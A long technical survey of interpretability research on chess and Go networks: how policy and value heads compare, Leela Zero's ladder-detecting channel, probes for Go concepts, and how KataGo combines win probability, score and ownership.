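The network takes a position and one legal move as input and assigns probabilities to 128 equal intervals between 0% and 100%. Its value estimate for the move is the average of the intervals, weighted by these probabilities. The program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate. The network isn't given the board after the move, so it has to compute the move's effects within a single pass. When Leela's value head is used to compare moves one move ahead, it receives the position that results from each move.

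This is close to the account in which a network estimates each move's chance of winning and picks the best move, except that ordinary code outside the network compares the estimates.

The largest version, with 270 million weights, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, where every move of the solution had to be right. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appear in the training data, so the network can't have memorised most of the answers. Against other programs on Lichess its rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest the rating was lower because people often resign lost games that the network might not have managed to win, ratings in the two groups of opponents are poorly matched, and programs punish tactical mistakes more severely.

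### Three things to predict

The team also compared three training targets, using a smaller network with 9 million weights. The Elo columns in the table give each version's lead over the one trained to imitate Stockfish's moves.

| What the network predicts | How the program chooses | Puzzles solved | Elo, same games | Elo, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The value of each move | Highest estimate | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
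| The value of a position | The resulting position that is worst for the opponent | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Stockfish's best move | Most probable move | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

Rating every move gives about 30 times as many training examples per game as rating positions or imitation. Its advantage over rating positions disappeared when each version trained on 40 million examples, so that advantage came from the amount of data. Both value-based versions still beat imitation by about 250 points.

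Ruoss and colleagues think imitation does worse because its target contains less information. It records only which move was best, not by how much. They suspect that training on Stockfish's full distribution over moves would close most of the gap, but they didn't test this. The visit counts that train Leela's policy head are such a distribution, so Leela's two heads should be closer in strength than the imitation and value networks are.

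### Leela playing from one head at a time

Several groups have measured how well networks play chess when a value estimate directly chooses the moves. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, tested a Leela network with 243 million weights. Monroe and colleagues later tested a newer Leela network with 191 million weights and an older convolutional one. All three groups set the rating of DeepMind's 270-million-weight network at 2299, so their ratings are roughly comparable.

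| Network | Measured by | Policy head alone, Elo | One-move value comparison, Elo | Puzzles, policy | Puzzles, value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Ruoss and colleagues | 1777 | 1992 | 56.1% | 82.0% |
| Leela, T82 | Ruoss and colleagues | 2292 | 2418 | 88.6% | 95.9% |
| Leela, convolutional | Monroe and colleagues | 2096 | 2168 | 82.1% | 92.5% |
| Leela, 243 million weights | Monroe and Chalmers | 2347 | 2385 | 93.5% | 97.6% |
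| Leela, 191 million weights | Monroe and colleagues | 2374 | 2466 | 93.5% | 97.2% |

T82 is probably the network in which Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead. Ruoss and colleagues describe it as convolutional, but its name and size match the transformer that Sandmann and colleagues analysed.

Choosing moves by comparing the value head's estimates one move later is stronger in every row than using the policy head's single pass, by 38 to 126 points for the Leela networks and 215 for AlphaZero. It also uses far more computation. Monroe and Chalmers describe it as "emulating a search of depth 1", and that one move of search may account for the whole advantage.

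The policy head also shows that good play doesn't require explicitly comparing moves. With one pass per move, the 243-million-weight Leela network outplayed DeepMind's largest network, which used about 30 times as much computation to rate every move. This result doesn't isolate the effect of how each network chooses moves, because Leela's network also has an architecture designed for chess and learned from search results.

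Leela Chess Zero's developers had made a similar comparison soon after the DeepMind results appeared. In *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024), they tested their networks on 1,000 Lichess puzzles rated between 2200 and 2800. They found that BT4's policy head solved more puzzles than DeepMind's network did by comparing values. The exact margin is uncertain because they read DeepMind's scores off a published chart instead of running that network, and they used only one of BT4's several policy heads. They also report that comparing values typically performs about 150 points better on puzzles than using the policy head.

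These scores are now mostly of historical interest. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings from the Computer Chess Rating Lists of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, both using search. These ratings are not on the Lichess scale. Lin and colleagues report that BT4 without search won all five games against a player rated above 2100.

### Where the estimate fails

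DeepMind's program has trouble finishing games from winning positions. The top interval of its scale begins at 99.2%, which corresponds to a lead of about 13 pawns, and also includes every forced mate. In one game, the 9-million-weight version could have mated in three turns but started a mate in five, because both moves had the same label in training. It keeps no record of its plan and may switch to another on the next turn. Each delay adds a small risk of a mistake, and the program sometimes draws or loses such games.

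For games on Lichess, the team let Stockfish choose among the five best moves when all five had estimates above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agreed. The program also scores a move as 50% if it would produce the same position for the third time, which is a draw. The Lichess ratings therefore depend partly on these rules and on Stockfish, although mainly in positions that the network had already won.

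The Hex program that Lovering and colleagues studied also took longer than necessary to win, which does no harm if the win is certain. A chess program that treats two winning moves as equal may still fail to win, because its value estimates are imperfect.

Chess masters who reviewed the program's games found other errors. In one game it strongly favoured a rook capture on b4 and rated Black's position as better, while Stockfish preferred White. One move later, the program's estimate reversed. The masters also noted that a single tactical blunder decided most of the games it lost to other engines. In one of these, it captured a pawn with a bishop and lost the bishop to a simple pawn advance.

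### Policy and value in smaller games

In chess, researchers have to rely on Stockfish to say which positions are winning. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, by Grupen and colleagues, avoids this by using games simple enough to solve completely. The team's misalignment score is the KL divergence between the search's move probabilities and value-based ones, which it calculates from the value estimates $v$ after each move:

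$$\pi_v(a)=\frac{e^{v(a)}}{\sum_b e^{v(b)}}$$

A higher score means greater disagreement.

On ordinary tic-tac-toe, the team checked every legal position. The program played perfectly with search, but its value head made large errors, mostly in positions it had seen rarely or never in training. In some of these positions, the move probabilities favoured a winning move while the value head predicted a loss. In Leela's forgotten puzzles, the policy head is wrong instead, so neither output is consistently more accurate.

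For 4×4 tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, researchers made trained programs play their lowest-rated moves, which led to positions that the search had neglected. They kept the endgames where the squared error of the value estimate was above 1, out of a maximum of 4.

| | 4×4 tic-tac-toe | Connect Four |
|---|---|---|
| Positions found | 10,241 | 52,768 |
| Average squared value error | 2.63 | 2.36 |
| The same after the fix | 1.20 | 1.29 |
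| Misalignment score | 1.41 | 0.975 |
| The same after the fix | 0.327 | 0.425 |

The fix is to train the program to choose some of its moves by comparing values, and to add rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped copies of positions that the value head rates inconsistently.

The errors in the table are large partly because the team selected positions for their large errors. The misalignment score also doesn't reach zero even when the policy and the values agree completely. In a Connect Four position with seven legal moves, one winning and six losing, the formula gives the winning move a probability of only 55% even when the values are exactly correct. A policy that rightly gives that move 100% therefore gets a misalignment score of 0.59, so some of the reported misalignment may come from the formula.

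This may also explain the team's tic-tac-toe result. A version trained from random starting positions saw every position many times and learned accurate values, but still had a high misalignment score. Grupen and colleagues take this as evidence that values can be accurate without being consistent with the policy. But a confident policy with accurate values would also get a high score under this formula. The evidence that value estimates get worse in unfamiliar positions doesn't depend on the formula and is more convincing.

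### Shuffled starting positions

Chess960 shuffles the pieces' starting places, which makes memorised openings useless and so tests play in unfamiliar positions. Ruoss and colleagues entered their 9-million-weight network in Chess960 games on Lichess, where it was rated 1539, compared with 2054 in ordinary chess. The two ratings come from different groups of opponents, so the 515-point difference is only approximate. The team published no Chess960 test of the 270-million-weight network.

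The October 2025 study *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* probed that larger network for human concepts. It cites the weakness in Chess960 but doesn't measure it. Players rated above 2200 labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each of six concepts, such as a knight outpost (a square where a knight is hard to drive away) or control of the centre. The ordinary chess positions came from the Strategic Test Suite. The researchers recorded the network's activations while it rated its chosen move, and trained three kinds of probe on them. The table gives each probe's accuracy, averaged over the six concepts.

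| Probe | Trained and tested on ordinary chess | Trained on ordinary chess, tested on Chess960 | Trained and tested on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse direction | 82.1% | 73.9% | 72.0% |
| Logistic regression | 76.5% | 69.3% | 65.3% |
| Small network reading all inputs | 62.5% | 55.1% | 59.5% |

Accuracy is 7 to 8 points lower on average in Chess960 than in ordinary chess, and the drop for individual concepts ranges from 1.5 to 11.7 points. The abstract reports a drop of 10–20%, which is larger than most of these results. The researchers conclude that the network relies on "sophisticated pattern matching rather than conceptual understanding".

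These results give only limited support for that conclusion. A probe trained on ordinary positions may transfer badly even if the network represents the concept equally well in both games. The probes in the last column should help to rule this out, but they had only 40 examples of each concept. The study also doesn't test whether altering the directions it finds changes the network's estimates. The fall in accuracy between early and late layers is even harder to interpret, because this network's last layers only need to produce the winning chance for one move.

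Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) report more mixed results in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained a network of about the same size to imitate Stockfish's best moves, after removing every position that could arise only through pawn promotion. On Lichess, its rating was 1571 in Chess960 and 1550 in ordinary chess. Against five weakened versions of Stockfish, however, its relative rating fell from +88 in ordinary chess to −110 in Chess960, although Stockfish played the first ten turns for both sides in those Chess960 games.

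Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people, like the network, lose their memorised openings in Chess960, while Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position. If so, a rating against people understates how much strength the network loses in Chess960. The network also did well on puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces, solving 54.7% of them compared with 58.8% of familiar ones. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, it made legal moves 90.2% of the time but matched Stockfish's choice only 2.0% of the time, so its knowledge of how pieces move carried over much better than its judgment of which moves were good.

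### Patterns inside a win estimate

Ruoss and colleagues argue that their results support treating large transformers as a way to approximate algorithms rather than as "mere" recognisers of statistical patterns. The network rates positions it has never seen, and it tends to improve with depth. Among versions with the same number of weights, the two-layer version solved 54.7% of puzzles and the sixteen-layer version solved 81.3%, as one would expect if the layers carried out successive steps of a calculation. However, the trend is noisy, as the four-layer version did worse than the two-layer one.

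The fall in Chess960, however, suggests that the network did not learn Stockfish's search procedure. That search doesn't depend on where the pieces started, so a network that had learned it should lose little when they are shuffled, but the smallest network lost about 500 points. It may instead have learned what Stockfish's answers look like in positions that people usually reach. When common positions appeared in the training data as often as they do in real games, instead of once each, the share of puzzles solved fell from 83.3% to 49.9%.

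A program can choose every move because it has the highest estimated chance of winning, while the estimates themselves come from learned patterns. By Hubinger and colleagues' definition, the selection step resembles an optimizer with winning as its objective, but people wrote the code for this step.

This limits what researchers can learn about Leela from unfamiliar positions. If Leela plays badly in them, its policy head may be applying patterns directly to moves, or it may be comparing estimates that are wrong. In DeepMind's program, apart from the effect of rules added by hand, a bad move always means that the network rated it at least as highly as the better ones. For Leela, researchers would have to find the estimates for individual moves inside the trunk and check whether errors in those estimates lead to the bad moves.

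## Ladders and Go terms inside Go networks

The look-ahead that researchers have traced in Leela covers a handful of moves. In a ladder, a common Go tactic, one player chases the other's stones across the board for dozens of moves, and a single stone far from the start of the chase can decide whether it succeeds. A network that judges ladders correctly has to use information from distant parts of the board, and it may have to work out where the chase leads.

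### How a ladder works

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the points of a 19×19 grid, and the stones never move. The empty points directly above, below, left and right of a stone are its liberties. Connected stones of one colour form a group and share their liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and takes it off the board. A group with one liberty left is in atari. At the end, each player scores the points they occupy or surround.

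In a ladder, the attacker keeps putting a group in atari. The defender extends the group each time but never gets more than two liberties, and the attacker fills one of them. In an invented example, with columns numbered from the left and rows from the bottom, White has stones on (10, 10) and (10, 9), Black has stones on (10, 11), (11, 10), (11, 9) and (9, 10), and it is Black's turn.

| Move | Player | Point | White's liberties afterwards |
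|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | (10, 8) | (9, 9) |
| 2 | White | (9, 9) | (8, 9) and (9, 8) |
| 3 | Black | (8, 9) | (9, 8) |
| 4 | White | (9, 8) | (8, 8) and (9, 7) |

The same four moves then repeat one column further left and one row further down, until Black captures the whole group in the corner on move 33.

If White also has a stone on (3, 3), the first 23 moves can go as before, but on move 24 White plays (4, 3) and connects to that stone. The group then has three liberties, and Black can't catch it. Go players call a stone like the one on (3, 3) a ladder breaker. With the breaker on the board, Black shouldn't start the ladder, although the stones around (10, 8) are the same in both positions.

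The stones near the start of the ladder therefore don't determine the result on their own. But a player doesn't have to calculate 24 moves, because a simple ladder follows a fixed diagonal, and the player can often just check whether a white stone is in its way. So a network that judges ladders correctly may be looking ahead, or it may be applying a rule about diagonals.

Go programs have often played ladders badly. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaZero, often mishandled ladders, which novices learn early. In *How LZ reads out ladders*, a post on a Go forum, xela points out that a program with search can get a ladder right in two ways. The policy head may favour the correct move immediately, or the search may play the ladder out, which can take about 60 moves.

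### Leela Zero's ladder judgment

In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023), Haoxing Du, then an intern at Redwood Research, studied what Leela Zero's network does without search. Du used the largest version, which has 47 million weights and 40 layers. Each layer has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for each point on the board. The input contains the last eight positions and whose turn it is, but nothing about ladders.

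The network is convolutional, and information can travel at most two points in any direction per layer. In the invented position, the breaker is seven columns away from Black's move, so the breaker can affect that move only after at least four layers.

Du generated 50 pairs of boards on which Black could continue a ladder, with the boards in each pair identical except that one had a breaker. Leela Zero's policy head gave the ladder move a geometric mean probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. The network can therefore judge at least simple ladders in a single pass.

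To find the responsible components, Du patched activations from the board with a breaker into the run on the board without one. The effect of each replacement is the share of the gap between the two boards that it closes:

$$\text{effect}=\frac{\log p_{\text{patched}}-\log p_{\text{no breaker}}}{\log p_{\text{breaker}}-\log p_{\text{no breaker}}}$$

At 0%, the replacement changes nothing. At 100%, the network rates the ladder move as if the breaker were on the board.

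Replacing channel 118 in the first five layers (0 to 4) had an effect of 79.9%. The next most important channel, 244, had an effect of 15.7%. Applied to the averages above, replacing channel 118 would lower the ladder move's probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%, and replacing 244 would lower it to about 27%. With channel 118 replaced, Leela Zero would mostly avoid the ladder in the invented position, even though there is no white stone on (3, 3). This replaces 1,805 numbers, one for each of the 361 points in each of the five layers.

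After these early layers, the computation spreads out. Du used path patching, which limits a replacement's effect to one route through the network, and found that layers before layer 10 have almost no direct effect on the policy head. They act through later layers, whose direct effects generally grow towards the end of the network. Some of the last layers instead make the network less confident in a good ladder. Of the 256 channels, 104 had an effect of less than 1%.

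### A rule about diagonals, or a calculation

Du wanted to know whether Leela Zero searches internally, and concluded that it reads ladders using "simple heuristics". The main reason is that the judgment appears in channel 118 about as early as information about the breaker can arrive. That is too early for a network that calculates one move per layer, but the timing alone doesn't rule out a faster calculation. In the invented position, the network would have to cover 24 moves in four layers, or six per layer. Those moves repeat the same short cycle, so a layer could conceivably handle several at once.

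Another of Du's results is better evidence against calculation. Moving one black stone to remove the ladder changed the policy head's output completely but left channel 118 almost the same. If the channel were playing out the ladder, its activations should have changed too. It seems instead to signal something like "a stone stands in this direction", and other parts of the network must determine whether this matters. Some channels looked as if they were playing out the ladder when Du plotted their activations, but they turned out to have no causal role in the judgment.

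The network's mistakes also suggest a learned rule. Its judgment was much worse when the ladder was already longer or shorter than usual, so the 50 pairs use only two starting lengths. Du suggests long ladders are rare in the training games because players usually don't play them out. The network also has a separate mechanism for each of the four directions in which a ladder can run. Most of the results concern ladders running from the upper right to the lower left, but two other researchers on the project found a similar early channel for each of the other directions.

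A commenter on the post, a self-described expert Go player, pointed to earlier examples of Leela Zero failing to detect that a large group was in atari. The commenter attributes this to such networks learning heuristics on top of heuristics, which almost always work, rather than a correct general method.

Du traced the formation of channel 118 to 154 combinations of layer and channel in layers 0 to 3, but together they reproduced an effect of only 31.5%, compared with 79.9% for the channel itself. Du doesn't explain how the network recognises the start of a ladder. Du also measured only the policy head's probability, so the results don't show whether channel 118 changes the network's estimate of who is winning.

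Du found that the value head combines the trunk's channels into a single 19×19 map, on which evidence for and against the player to move occupies two offset checkerboard patterns. The policy head draws heavily on one channel, 166, that looks like a map of the best moves. It keeps information about passing along the top edge of the board, and Du used this to predict which of four rotated copies of a position would make the network more likely to pass. The network was two to three times as likely to pass on that copy as on the others. These findings show where the two heads get their information, but not whether a ladder's expected result reaches the policy head as a winning chance.

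### Go terms in an imitation network and a self-play network

Du studied one tactic in one network. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) looked for many Go concepts, using comments that human reviewers had written about 10,000 games. They focused on the 9,524 games on full-size boards, which have 458,182 comments with a median length of 14 words.

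The team labelled positions in two ways. For four patterns (cuts, eyes, ladders and walls), they wrote rules to detect them on the board. An eye is an empty area that one colour completely surrounds, and a cut is a move that stops two enemy groups from connecting. For 30 common Go terms, they labelled each position by whether its comment used the term. These labels are noisier because reviewers often leave out what is obvious to both players.

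The researchers tested two networks. One learned to imitate moves from 228,000 games and reached a rating of about 1900 on a Go website. The other, the much stronger ELF OpenGo, learned through self-play. They trained a linear probe for every feature at every layer, as in the AlphaZero chess study. Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random position with the feature above a random position without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

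| Term in the comment | Meaning | Imitation network | Self-play network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ko | Repeated capture back and forth | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Reading | Calculating a sequence of moves | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Atari | Threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | Surrounded empty space | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Force | Requiring an immediate response | 0.58 | 0.58 |

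As a control, the team trained the same probes on 60 ordinary words, half of them as frequent as the Go terms. The probes predicted Go terms significantly better than the ordinary words, and they did significantly better on the imitation network than on an untrained network with the same design. But the control is imperfect. The word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than most Go terms, probably because it tends to appear alongside some of them.

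The patterns were easiest to read from early layers, with average scores of 0.96 for the imitation network and 0.98 for the self-play network. The Go terms were easiest to read from later layers, with averages of 0.68 and 0.70. Tomlin and colleagues infer that the later layers contain more abstract concepts, similar to those people use when they discuss a game. A simpler possibility is that a probe detects the kind of move that prompts a word rather than the concept behind it. Reviewers often comment on good and bad moves, which the later layers of a policy network help to predict.

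The two networks gave very similar results, with a correlation of 0.97 between their scores. Ko, eye, atari and overplay (an overly aggressive move) were noticeably easier to predict from the self-play network, but self-play may not be the reason, because the networks also differed in strength and in their inputs. The imitation network's input gave the number of liberties and marked the points affected by ko, while the self-play network's input included earlier positions. The word "reading", which Go players use to mean look-ahead, was slightly easier to predict from the weaker imitation network, so these probes give no evidence that self-play taught the network to look further ahead.

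Ladders were the hardest of the four patterns to read from either network, though easier to read from the self-play network than from the imitation network, which often played them wrongly. The ladder label marks only the start of a ladder, which is any move that extends a group from its last liberty and leaves it with exactly two, whether or not a breaker stands on the diagonal. The probes therefore show that the networks contain information about where ladders can begin, but not whether they contain information about how ladders end.

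### KataGo's ladder inputs

Du chose Leela Zero over the stronger KataGo because KataGo's network receives the answer to the ladder problem as part of its input. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes 18 yes-or-no features for each point on the board, four of which concern ladders. Three mark the stones that a player can capture in a ladder, in the current position and in the positions one and two turns earlier. The fourth marks the moves that would catch the opponent's stones in a ladder. AlphaGo, which beat the world champion Lee Sedol in 2016, also received ladder status as an input, according to *Learning to Play* (2026).

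In the invented position, these features would mark White's two stones and Black's move at (10, 8) if there is no white stone on (3, 3), and leave them unmarked if there is. So the network's inputs for the two boards would already differ near the start of the ladder. A probe for the ladder's result could succeed on the raw input, and replacing activations would mostly show how the network uses a result that other code computed. To study learned look-ahead in KataGo, researchers would have to remove these features and retrain the network, or choose tactics that the features don't cover.

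Two other choices by Wu make probing results from KataGo harder to interpret. Some of KataGo's layers use global pooling, which calculates the average and maximum of a channel over the whole board and passes them to every point. Information can cross the board in one such layer, so Du's argument from the speed of information doesn't apply to KataGo. KataGo also has an extra policy output that learns to predict the opponent's reply. Training therefore directly rewards the trunk for containing information about that reply, so a probe that finds this information wouldn't show that the network learned to look ahead because doing so helps it choose moves.

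When Wu removed KataGo's Go-specific inputs and two small rules about ending the game, training took about 1.55 times as long to reach the same strength. Wu removed them all at once, so the separate contribution of the ladder inputs is unknown. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) credits KataGo's modifications, including its ladder inputs, with protecting it from some known weaknesses of other Go networks.

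### Newer work on Go networks

A network's design affects how much it learns about the results of ladders. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared two ten-layer networks, both trained on a million games by strong human players. One was purely convolutional, while the other had three transformer layers among its ten, with attention heads like Leela's.

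The team collected 1,655,000 ladders from these games, with the defender escaping in half of the ladders. They froze both networks and trained a small additional output on each to predict whether the defender escapes. With uncertain predictions counted as wrong, accuracy on test ladders was 59.15% for the convolutional network and 80.01% for the one with transformer layers. Unlike the ladder label used by Tomlin and colleagues, this label depends on distant stones.

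The gap is good evidence that attention makes the result of a ladder easier to read. It doesn't show whether the network calculates the result or checks the diagonal, since either would make the prediction more accurate. Ju and colleagues show one position where an attention head attends to both three stones in danger and the distant stone they can connect to. This resembles the link between future and present squares in Leela, but it is a single example, and they didn't test whether removing the link changes the move.

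*When Search Teaches Style* (2025) shows that a policy head can also pick up a tactical habit from a simple preference in the search that generates its training games. The experiment added a preference for capturing and rescuing stones. Networks trained this way learned to propose such moves themselves, whereas a network trained without the preference gave them a probability of only about 0.003. The networks were very weak players, with four layers and about 1,300 training games, and the experiment looked only at their outputs.

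### How the Go evidence compares with chess

Judged by effect size, the evidence for Leela Zero's ladder channel is as strong as the evidence that the chess network Leela represents future moves. Converted to log-odds, the effect of replacing channel 118 is a drop of about 2.4 for the ladder move. In chess, Jenner and colleagues lowered the log-odds of the winning move by an average of 1.88 by replacing the activations on the third move's target square. The two numbers aren't directly comparable because Du replaced a channel across the whole board in five layers, while Jenner and colleagues replaced the activations on one square in one layer.

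The chess evidence is broader than Du's Go evidence. It covers 22,500 puzzles, compared with 50 pairs of generated boards, and uses ablations and probes as well as patching. Du's work identifies an important channel but traces only part of how that channel forms and affects the move.

In the chess study, the important squares are where a piece will land later, so the information on them may describe a future move, whereas channel 118 responds to a stone already on the board. The ladder result is therefore good causal evidence for a learned pattern, and it fits the account in which a network applies many such patterns without representing future moves.

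A Go network could still look several moves ahead in other positions, even if it needs a shortcut for ladders. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* found only small effects by the seventh move, while the breaker in the invented position first matters on move 24. A shortcut for ladders is easy to learn because nearly every move is forced and the path is a straight diagonal. Short fights in which the defender has several reasonable replies would be closer to the chess puzzles, and a better place to look for future moves inside a Go network.

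## What KataGo's value output is built from

Like the other networks described so far, KataGo's network estimates who will win. It also predicts the final score and the owner of every point on the board, so a person can see where on the board an expected win comes from.

### Three predictions from one head

At the end of a game of Go, White, who moves second, gets a compensation called komi, usually 7.5 points, on top of the points White occupies or surrounds. The result therefore follows from the score, and the score follows from who owns each point. KataGo's value head, as Wu describes it, has outputs at all three levels:

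- The ownership output gives each point a number from −1 (the opponent is certain to own it at the end) to +1 (the player to move is).
- The score output gives a probability for every possible final margin, with an average and a spread.
- The outcome output gives the probabilities of a win, a loss and no result, which can happen under some rules when positions repeat.

The trunk of the largest network in Wu's paper ends with 256 numbers for each point, which the value head reduces to 48. To get a point's ownership, the head takes a weighted sum of that point's 48 numbers and squeezes it into the range from −1 to +1. To get the win probability, it averages each of the 48 numbers over the whole board and passes the averages through a small network. KataGo therefore doesn't calculate its win probability from the ownership map, but the averages contain enough information to estimate roughly how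 much of the board each player will own. The small network may use them that way, though Wu doesn't test this.

### How ownership and score train the trunk

The ownership output adds this term to the loss:

$$-\frac{1.5}{b^2}\sum_{l}\sum_{p} o(l,p)\,\log\hat o(l,p)$$

Here $b$ is the width of the board, and $o(l,p)$ is 1 if player $p$ ends up owning point $l$, 0.5 if the players share it and 0 otherwise. $\hat o$ is the network's prediction of $o$. Dividing by $b^2$ averages the sum over the board. The term for predicting the winner also has a weight of 1.5, so the average error in predicting ownership counts as much as the error in predicting the result. Two smaller terms train the score output. One rewards predicting the exact margin, and the other rewards being close to it.

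These targets give the network much more feedback. In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu explains that a whole game provides only one signal about who won, so the part of the network that predicts the winner learns slowly. A finished game on a full-size board also provides 361 ownership labels. If a player loses because the network misjudged one corner, the ownership labels identify that corner, which the result alone can't do, and training can correct the trunk's activations there. KataGo plays its training games to the end instead of resigning, so these labels are easy to compute.

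Wu measured the benefit by training versions of KataGo that each lacked one component. Each version trained for about two days, and the table compares them after the same amount of computation.

| Removed component | Elo | Training time to reach the same strength |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1329 | 1.00 |
| Ownership and score targets | 1139 | 1.65 times as long |
| Global pooling | 1153 | 1.60 times as long |
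| Go-specific inputs and rules | 1168 | 1.55 times as long |
| Prediction of the opponent's reply | 1255 | 1.30 times as long |

Of the six components Wu tested, the ownership and score targets made the largest difference. A version with them would be expected to score about 75% against one without. The targets were still helping at the end of the runs, when the programs were about as strong as human professionals. Wu removed both targets together, so their separate contributions are unknown. The times are approximate because the runs were short.

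The ablation is good evidence that learning about territory helps the trunk learn to play. It is weaker evidence of how the trained network judges a position, since a network trained without these targets may come to represent territory anyway. KataGo is trained to predict territory and the opponent's reply, so probes for either would succeed. A successful territory probe therefore couldn't show that the win estimate depends on territory.

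### Reading a lead from the ownership map

Suppose, with invented numbers, that KataGo gives this ownership map from Black's point of view:

| Part of the board | Points | Ownership of each point | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure black area | 165 | +1 | +165 |
| Secure white area | 160 | −1 | −160 |
| Area of an unsettled white group | 36 | +0.5 | +18 |
| Komi | | | −7.5 |
| Expected margin | | | +15.5 |

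This map shows that Black's lead depends on the unsettled group. If the players shared those 36 points equally, Black would be 2.5 points behind.

The ownership map explains the expected margin better than it explains the win probability. An ownership of +0.5 means Black has about a 75% chance of getting the point. If all 36 points belong to one group that either lives or dies, Black wins by 33.5 points 75% of the time and loses by 38.5 otherwise. If each point were decided independently, Black would win more than 99% of the time. Both positions have the same map and the same expected margin. In the Go forum thread *Score mean versus probability*, xela gives a more extreme example, in which a player wins by 50 points if they kill a large group and loses by 2 if they don't. If the kill is unlikely, the player's expected score can be positive even though they will probably lose.

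It therefore matters which points change owner together. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) estimates this using KataGo's ownership map. The researchers placed a stone on a random empty point, recorded how much the ownership of each group and contested area shifted, and repeated this many times. The more strongly two areas shifted together, and the closer they were, the stronger the link between them. The researchers combined the links into one measure of tension, which is high when many groups depend on each other. Across many games, tension was largely independent of the win rate. They checked KataGo's ownership maps against Leela Zero and measured tension in games that each program played, but they didn't examine the activations of either network.

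### How score enters the search

KataGo's ownership output speeds up training but plays no part in choosing moves, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. The score output does. KataGo's search maximises a quantity called utility, which Wu defines for a final margin of $x$ points as

$$u(x)=\operatorname{sign}(x)+c\cdot\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{x-x_0}{b}\right)$$

The first part is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second part rewards a larger margin but flattens out and never exceeds $c$, which Wu set to 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 after that. The value $x_0$ is the average margin the network predicts at the start of the search. The search estimates the first part from the outcome output and the second from the predicted average and spread of the score. The sum of these two estimates replaces the average value $Q$ in the selection rule.

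Suppose the network expects to win by 10 points on a full-size board. Move A keeps the margin at 10 and wins 95% of the time, while move B raises the margin to 20 but wins only 93% of the time. The winning chances contribute 0.90 to A's utility and 0.86 to B's. With $c$ at 0.4, B's ten extra points add about 0.12, ignoring uncertainty about the score. KataGo therefore prefers B, whose utility is about 0.98, compared with 0.90 for A.

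Centring the curve on $x_0$ preserves the incentive to gain points when one side is far ahead. If $x_0$ were always zero, raising a 60-point lead to 70 would add only 0.01. The Hex program described earlier had no such incentive and took longer than necessary to win. Wu mainly wanted to make KataGo better for analysing human games and for games in which one player starts with extra stones.

In practice, the score may add little to the utility. The documentation for KataGo's analysis engine gives a sample result with a win rate of 86.7%, a lead of 8.2 points and a utility of 0.751. If a guaranteed win counts as 1, as in Wu's formula, the win rate accounts for 0.733 and the score for 0.018. Users can change the weights of both parts.

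KataGo's policy head learns from the visit counts of this search, so it learns to imitate choices that partly depend on the score margin. It may therefore be right to prefer a move with a slightly lower chance of winning. A one-move test of whether the policy head agrees with the value head would have to compare utilities, not just win probabilities.

### Breaking the estimate into interactions between stones

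The ownership map divides the expected score by area. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game and Let People Learn*, instead divided KataGo's win estimate among combinations of stones. They took a position from a game KataGo played against itself, picked five white and five black stones, and left the others in place. They then made a board for every combination of keeping or removing those ten stones, 1,024 in all, and recorded White's log-odds of winning, $v$, on each.

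An AND interaction is the effect of having a whole set of stones on the board, beyond the effects of its smaller subsets. For a set $S$ it is

$$I_{\text{and}}(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T)$$

where $v(T)$ is White's log-odds when only the stones in $T$ remain, apart from the background. An OR interaction takes effect as soon as any stone in the set is present. The table gives two invented examples with white stones A and B.

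| Stones present | A and B work together | Either stone saves a group |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.2 | 1 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 |
| Both | 1.5 | 1 |

In the middle column, A is worth 0.2 and B is worth 0.3, so the AND interaction between them is 1.5 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 1.0. In the right-hand column, the values can be described with three AND terms (1 for A, 1 for B and −1 for the pair) or with one OR interaction of 1.

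The same output can therefore be split in many ways. Zhou and colleagues use an optimisation procedure that looks for the split with the smallest total size, which here would be the OR interaction. They let each of the 1,024 outputs differ from its true value by up to 0.38 to allow for noise, enough to turn a 50% winning chance into 59%. They also subtract a learned constant for each level of imbalance between white and black stones. KataGo's estimate flattens when one side has many more stones, and without this correction the flattening would appear as interactions among large sets of stones.

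### Whether a few interactions are enough

Zhou and colleagues typically needed 100 to 250 of the 2,046 possible AND and OR interactions to account for KataGo's value output on one position. Across 50 positions, more than 90% of the interactions had small effects. Before the correction for imbalance, 80–85% were negligible.

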